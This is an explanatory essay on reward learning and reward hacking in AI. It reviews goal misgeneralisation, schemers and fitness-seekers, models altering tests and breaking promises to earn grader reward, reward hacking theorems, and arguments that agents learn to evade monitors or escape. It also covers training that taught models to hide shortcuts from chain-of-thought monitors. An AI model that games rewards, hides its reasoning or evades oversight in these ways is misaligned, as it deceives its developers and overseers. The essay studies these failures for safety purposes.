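Even a correct reward can leave an agent with the wrong aim. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for a different goal.

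Success rates can make an agent seem to be looking for coins when it isn't. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with this training got the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at staying out of the lava.

The agents might have been aiming for the wall or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that an agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

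This agent had an actor and a critic, like the program that learned to balance a pole. The critic's predictions of reward were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin didn't discernibly change them. But the actor ran past the place where they were highest. The critic's predictions had helped shape the actor during training, but the actor didn't use them to decide where to go. So even though part of the system predicted reward, the agent as a whole wasn't pursuing it.

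The original training could not have favoured "get the coin" over "go right", because both earned the same reward on every level. More varied levels largely solved the problem. Agents went for the coin much more often when it was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in it. Using several kinds of level narrowed down which goal an agent learned, much as Amin and Singh had used several mazes to narrow down which reward an agent was pursuing.

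When the reward doesn't distinguish between two goals, the result depends on what the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to reward. In another maze, agents earned reward only by opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so looking for keys led to more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it had no use for half of them. It may just have learned to go towards keys, so we don't need to suppose that it valued them as a miser values money.

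### Motives that earn the same reward

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, starts by asking which motives would cause training to preserve them. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to their original post, describes three possibilities. Consider an AI that writes programs and gets a reward when they pass certain tests. It can cheat by copying the expected answers into the program. At least three kinds of AI would do so:

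- a fitness-seeker, which wants reward, or wants training to preserve its present motives, for its own sake;
- a schemer, which wants something else in the long run, such as power, and cheats so that training will preserve it until the company puts it to use;
- a kludge, which has a collection of narrower aims that paid off in training, such as making tests pass and flattering the user.

All three cheat in training and earn the same reward, but they may behave very differently afterwards. Given the chance, a fitness-seeker might take control of its own grading, while a kludge would probably go on making tests pass. A schemer might try to switch off the systems that monitor it.

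So cheating to get reward is weak evidence that an AI wants reward. We can't predict from Mallen and Shlegeris's model which of the three we'll get, since all of them do equally well in training. We'd also need to know which motives the AI already had and which were easiest for it to learn. The model also leaves out the possibility that an AI may change its motives by reflecting on them. The follow-up acknowledges this, and its author thinks it could turn out to matter more than anything in the model.

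Wanting reward would not necessarily make an AI dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a desire to hunger, which evolution gave people because food kept their ancestors alive. Someone who can easily buy lunch has little reason to steal it, and an AI that could easily get what it wanted might have little reason to evade its developers. This would hold only if the AI's desire were as easy to satisfy as hunger.

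### Random rewards that improved mathematics

A reward can change an agent even when the agent can do nothing to earn more of it. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

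The model can't have been pursuing reward in the last case, because every answer had the same chance of getting it. The rewards also didn't reinforce good mathematics in Skinner's sense, because they didn't depend on whether the mathematics was good.

Shao and colleagues noticed that the model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 61% of these answers and did much worse without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. The researchers got much of the improvement without any training by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama and another model, OLMo 2, mostly did not improve with random or wrong rewards, and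 some versions got worse.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards favour Python because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one round of training changes the probability of each piece of text. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.1 can go up to 0.12 or down to 0.08. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but the upper limit never stops it from rising, because 20% more than 0.9 is over 1. If the rewards push words up and down at random, the limits will on balance favour whatever the model was already likely to write. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs improved by chance.

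Other researchers dispute this explanation, and some doubt the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised results, and argued that the papers had understated the models' starting scores. This is a reasonable worry about Qwen, since Shao and colleagues themselves found that even a prompt of meaningless filler text could raise its score a lot. A better prompt alone might therefore have produced part of the gain.

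Qwen may also have already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when Qwen was given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the random rewards make Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse.

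Yet memory and clipping probably don't fully explain why random rewards can improve a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which models other than Qwen also improved, possibly because stronger models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, but it leaves the question open.

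Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it was trained on. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training on text and one from slightly later, when it had begun training on more specialised material. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated problems.

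| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of earlier version | Average gain of later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more in both cases, so the difference must lie in the learner. Mao and colleagues also report that the later version went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run. The averages are better evidence, because identifying the best of sixteen random runs requires knowing the correct answers.

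They then replaced the training questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one run with random rewards rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction seems to have brought out mathematical habits that random rewards could then strengthen.

Animals also bring habits to their training, as the Brelands found when their pigs began rooting instead of delivering coins. But the resemblance is fairly superficial. The pigs were hungry and could taste the food, whereas Qwen never perceived its rewards. If clipping explains Qwen's improvement, the cause was a limit in the training program that an engineer can switch off. The pigs' ways of handling food evolved, while Qwen's habit of writing Python came from earlier training. The Brelands' work is a reason to check what a model tends to do before rewarding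 it, but it won't help us predict those tendencies.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model is pursuing reward by changing its beliefs about what earns reward, much as Spence and Lippitt changed what their rats needed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with models from OpenAI. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

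Højmark and colleagues trained each model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They did not describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because models may recognise such a prompt as a test. One model did what the user wanted because it thought graders would reward that. One copy of each model learned from the documents that graders prefer a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer a longer one, and another copy learned the reverse. If the documents had mentioned only the graders, a helpful model might have concluded that users liked the compact style too. None of the documents described how an AI behaves, so the models had no example to imitate.

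The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before the model had any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader.

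The most worrying result was that the honesty of a late version of the model evidently depended a great deal on whether it thought honesty would earn a good score. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its work only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, but 9% of the time if it had learned that graders reward honesty and leadership wants the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

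This supports the reply to Turner that training can strengthen a language model's existing thoughts about graders. It doesn't show that the model valued the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its aims. Their evidence of an increase comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the extra documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

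Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, it behaved differently and earned less reward. This is better evidence than the signs alone because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

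Merely promising a model a reward seems to have little effect. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five models play puzzle games in which they could cheat, for example by opening a hidden file with the solution. They gave every model three kinds of prompt: one just told it to win, another promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing, and the third threatened to replace it if it failed. The threats and promises made little difference, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less under pressure. But a model may not treat a promise in a prompt as real, and this reward played no part in its training, so the result doesn't contradict the one for o3.

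### Giving a model permission to cheat

Learning to cheat appears to make models follow graders' preferences more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used the compact Python style when it believed the grader preferred it. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the difference was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to alter them.

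In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this kind of spread in reinforcement learning environments from the company's production training. Models that learned to cheat there also behaved worse in other situations. The bad behaviour spread less when the prompt during training presented cheating as acceptable, even though the models still cheated and earned reward for it.

The action and the reward were the same with either prompt, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. A model that cheats against instructions may learn to ignore what people want, while one that cheats with permission is still doing as it was told. Thorndike's law fits part of this, because it connects a response with the situation in which it occurs, and the prompt is part of the model's situation. But his cats' situation was a box with a loop of wire in it, whereas the sentence that gave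 the model permission could make a difference only because the model understood it.

Permission may also hide the problem instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies, a model can still misbehave when something in its context triggers the behaviour. A model that learned to cheat with permission might behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles the one from its training. Testers would have to try such prompts too before concluding that the remedy had worked.

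## Can a designer know in advance what a reward will produce?

The designer of an AI agent has to write a reward for behaviour that doesn't exist yet. Designers can also seldom measure exactly what they want, so they use a measurable proxy reward instead. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the designer's purpose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a human example, in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

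They also mention a well-known program that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in 2016. It was supposed to win a boat race, but it steered the boat in circles to collect powerups, the bonus items that earned it points.

### Points for the wrong behaviour

Chomsky complained that Skinner never settled what counts as one response in speech. In training, a reward does settle what counts as one response, because the score doesn't distinguish between actions that always earn the same amount. But the designer may have divided the behaviour differently. Whoever gave points for powerups in the racing game presumably thought of collecting them as part of racing, but training strengthened the collecting without the racing.

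Language models can have a subtler version of this problem. No program can check whether medical advice is good in the way that it can check a sum, so researchers write a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria, and have another model decide which of them an answer meets. The reward is usually a weighted sum. If there are no penalties, it is

R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

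Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish baby has ten criteria, each worth 0.1. One is to tell the parents correctly whether to go to hospital, and another is to remind them to give the baby fluids. If the model gets the hospital decision right half the time, getting it right every time would take medical judgement and add only 0.05 to its average reward. Mentioning two easy things that it now leaves out would add 0.2.

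*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with rewards of this kind. On medical questions, the model's score on the sort of detailed checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria included whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

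The second score came from a model, not a doctor. But two models that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's medical advice more often, one in about 66% of pairs and the other in about 94%.

The designers could have predicted much of this without training a model. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them and checked how the reward changed. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower it. Removing the key decision from an answer and adding a medical term would therefore raise its score.

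The same check was a poorer guide to other subjects. Every rubric rewarded correct but unrequested material, which added 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. After training, the score on the separate criteria fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue. It rose by 16 in writing, where the check had pointed to nearly as much damage as in medicine. The researchers suggest that models may work extra material into a story but simply append it to medical advice, though they leave the question open. A designer can check what a reward favours, but still has to find out how a model will earn it.

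### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues studied when a designer can stop worrying about this. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if the two rewards rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The test is demanding because it covers every possible policy, not just the best one. They chose it because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. A better training method can also find new behaviour under an old reward, as when a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulator.

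Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it, because the proxy never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

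Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each. The other two rooms are worth 2.5 together, so the proxy correctly ranks them above the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy still ranks the other two rooms above it, which is now wrong.

Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Take the one that pays for the attic and bedroom:

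| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic with a 60% chance, and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic with a 50% chance, and always clean the kitchen | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that such conflicts arise very generally. If a designer allows every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

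The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F^π(s, a)

F^π(s, a) is how often policy π takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted, and the sum covers every state and action. If two rewards weigh actions differently enough to rank any two policies differently, some small change in how often the agent takes each action will raise one total and lower the other. In the table, the agent cleans the attic slightly more and the kitchen much less. The proof requires only enough freedom to make such small changes in any direction, so the result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum or only those with almost no randomness.

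The result is less bleak if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this proof needs an extra condition, which rules out a special case and leaves the main conclusion intact. But a designer can know that an unhackable proxy exists without knowing how to write one, and a neural network can usually make the small policy adjustments that make a proxy hackable.

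However, a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition counts policies that an agent is very unlikely to find. A dishwashing robot could, in principle, solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Its proxy would wrongly rank this below clean dishes, but the designer can ignore the error because the robot is very unlikely to learn such a policy. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict for this reason. They cite experiments by Pan and others, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so early success is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

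*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test. It counts an agent trained on the proxy as hacking only if the agent does worse, by the true reward, than a base policy such as typical human driving. This is closer to what most people mean by hacking. It also requires the designer to know at least enough about the true reward to tell whether the agent drives worse than people do.

Even with a perfect reward, designers would still have trouble predicting the behaviour of agents that plan with a model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over a large set of policies, an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. An agent can then choose a plan that earns a lot of reward in its model but little in reality.

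### From harmless hacks to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when it would be disastrous. They study "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it. Such rewards are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

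In their model, the agent knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy stays fixed and contains limited information about what the designer wants. They compare two kinds of ignorance:

- An agent might follow a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
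- An agent might know the world thoroughly but maximise a reward that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something nobody could live in.

Marklund and colleagues assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between them. They conclude that, under their conditions, virtually any fixed consequentialist reward leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information, since a person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit. The designer could instead limit the agent's abilities, and they prove that the right limit both prevents catastrophe and gives valuable results.

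The proof's relevance depends on whether its assumptions hold in practice. A world chosen to maximise a random reward would plausibly be terrible, but a reward model trained on human choices is not random, and how much information is enough depends on how complicated people's wishes are. The proof also assumes that the agent maximises its proxy, whereas the agents in CoinRun learned to run right even though they were rewarded for getting the coin. Finally, it assumes that the proxy can't depend on the environment once the designer's wishes are given, which leaves out designers who watch an agent, find a loophole and close it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can typically fix reward hacking by changing the objective, so their worry makes most sense for failures that nobody gets a chance to fix.

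### Rewards that depend only on what an observer can see

Behaviourists explained animals by their observable behaviour. Byrnes (2025), in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The definition covers nearly every reward in use, including a reward model that scores a chatbot's answers. Byrnes argues that powerful agents trained with such rewards will end up scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to do serious harm.

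A penalty for stealing applies only when the agent is caught. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to steal in training, gains 1 from each theft and loses 100 whenever a monitor catches it. The monitor would miss 5 of the 100 thefts. An agent that never steals earns 0, and one that always steals loses heavily. An agent that can recognise the 5 safe chances and takes only those earns 5. The reward therefore favours an agent that avoids getting caught over one that never steals.

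Byrnes expects this motive to spread from small deceptions to large ones. If an agent could secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet, the copy could gather money and computing power and help with almost anything the agent wanted. The argument is mainly about future agents that plan and learn more like humans. Byrnes thinks it would also apply to language models if most of their abilities came from reinforcement learning, which was not yet true in 2025.

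One answer is to set traps by giving the agent fake chances to steal and penalising it when it takes them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to escape, and will leave if a riot opens the gates. The traps teach the prisoner which chances are real. This is a fair point about people who already want to get out, but it doesn't show that training creates such a wish.

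Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so an agent may learn it first. Byrnes answers that agents easily learn exceptions that earn reward. In Pac-Man, for example, they learn to avoid ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue. This is right if the agent has often got away with breaking rules. But if the monitor had caught all 100 thefts, both motives would have earned 0, and nothing in the reward would have led the agent to learn the exception. So the argument depends partly on how many violations go unnoticed in training, which designers can try to estimate by planting some themselves.

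A commenter on the post objected that training rewards an agent only for what it achieves within a limited time, so a plan that succeeds years later would never receive any reward. Byrnes pointed out that people plan much further ahead than any reward they have experienced, as when a ten-year-old plans a thirty-year career. The commenter also argued that monitors don't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes accepted that good monitors might stop an agent from escaping, but not that they would stop it from wanting to escape.

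Evidence about how far bad habits spread is mixed. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating. Elsewhere, it behaved worse than usual only when it thought someone was grading it.

Byrnes would prefer rewards that also depend on what happens inside an agent, as he thinks some human social drives do. But another commenter observed that an agent might learn to fake the internal signs too, and Byrnes partly agreed. An agent that gains by looking sincere could exploit any imperfect measure of sincerity.

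### When Google penalised the reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a partial view of what lies behind their behaviour. But this writing is also behaviour, so a model penalised for reasoning that plans a shortcut can reduce the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which this happened. Google had penalised the model for taking shortcuts, and had accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's longer safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose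 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in vocabulary must then have come from the model saying less about the shortcuts it still mentioned, or from changes elsewhere in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the training by the vocabulary would have thought it was working.

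The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. But in a similar run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

Thorndike's cats in box Z licked themselves because licking opened the door. A visitor who took the licking as a sign that a cat was dirty would have been wrong, although licking might have been a good sign of this in other cats. Rewarding a behaviour can stop it from being good evidence of what it usually indicates.

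Such accidents are easy to miss. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that those models learned to hide anything. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that models in earlier research learned to hide their reasoning in some experiments but not in others.

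According to *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI found that an older model, GPT-4o, could catch the more capable o3-mini cheating at programming by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than looking only at its actions and answers. Adding the monitor to the reward improved agents when the researchers trained on it lightly, but OpenAI also found a reason to be careful about using the reasoning this way. Google says it does not use its monitors' outputs as a training signal, so that the monitors remain useful, in a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on its safety report.

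### What designers can do that animal trainers could not

The Brelands saw their pigs begin to root and could change the task, but they couldn't return a pig to its untrained state and try again with a different reward. Designers can do this as often as they can afford. They can train copies of one model on several rewards, keep some tests out of training, and compare the results. The researchers who studied medical rubrics did all of this:

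| How training used the checklist | Checklist score | Score on doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Added up the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added them up, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added them up with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Put them in groups, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Gave one overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
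| Rewrote the groups and added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length was not the main problem. Grouping the criteria helped, even though their wording stayed the same. If the hospital decision and the reasons for it are in one group, a model gets nothing for the reasons when the decision is wrong. The last method, ProRubric, also cancels the marks for a group if the answer does something such as delay urgent care. This recovered about 11 of the 28 points lost. The group scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by doing well in another. ProRubric's answers were also still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

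The model did better on the doctors' criteria when the researchers trained it to copy existing answers than when they used any of these rewards. It scored 66.3, well above the untrained model. But a larger model trained this way lost 12 points on a test of difficult science questions. This method also requires someone to have good answers already.

Marklund and colleagues' advice to limit the agent was hard to follow here. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored the score on the doctors' criteria only when it was strong enough to stop the model learning. Early stopping would have had to come very early, because when the additive training was repeated, that score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

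Designers can also measure cheating directly. Roth and colleagues planted ways to cheat in 21 games and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. The 12 models cheated at an average rate of 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models the researchers tested this way but didn't eliminate it. A model that had cheated once in a series of word games almost always cheated again.

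These measurements of one kind of cheating don't predict another kind well. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of trials. A designer who had tested only with the hidden file would have concluded that the model was honest. Tests like these can also detect only the kinds of cheating that someone has thought of.

When feedback does reveal a fault, a designer can correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for this and proves, under its assumptions, that an agent which maximises the repaired proxy will score at least as well as a reference policy on the true reward. This is a guarantee against hacking in the looser sense used in *Correlated Proxies*. The repaired proxy may still rank some policies wrongly, so the result is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

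Another remedy is to assume that models will take shortcuts and train them to say so. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe experiments in which a prompt hinted at the answer that would earn a reward, even when that answer was wrong, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. Models usually followed the hint and invented a justification. Models first trained to acknowledge such hints still learned to exploit them, but almost always admitted it. It matters that the honesty training came first and that the later reward for following hints, unlike Google's accidental penalty, did not punish admissions.
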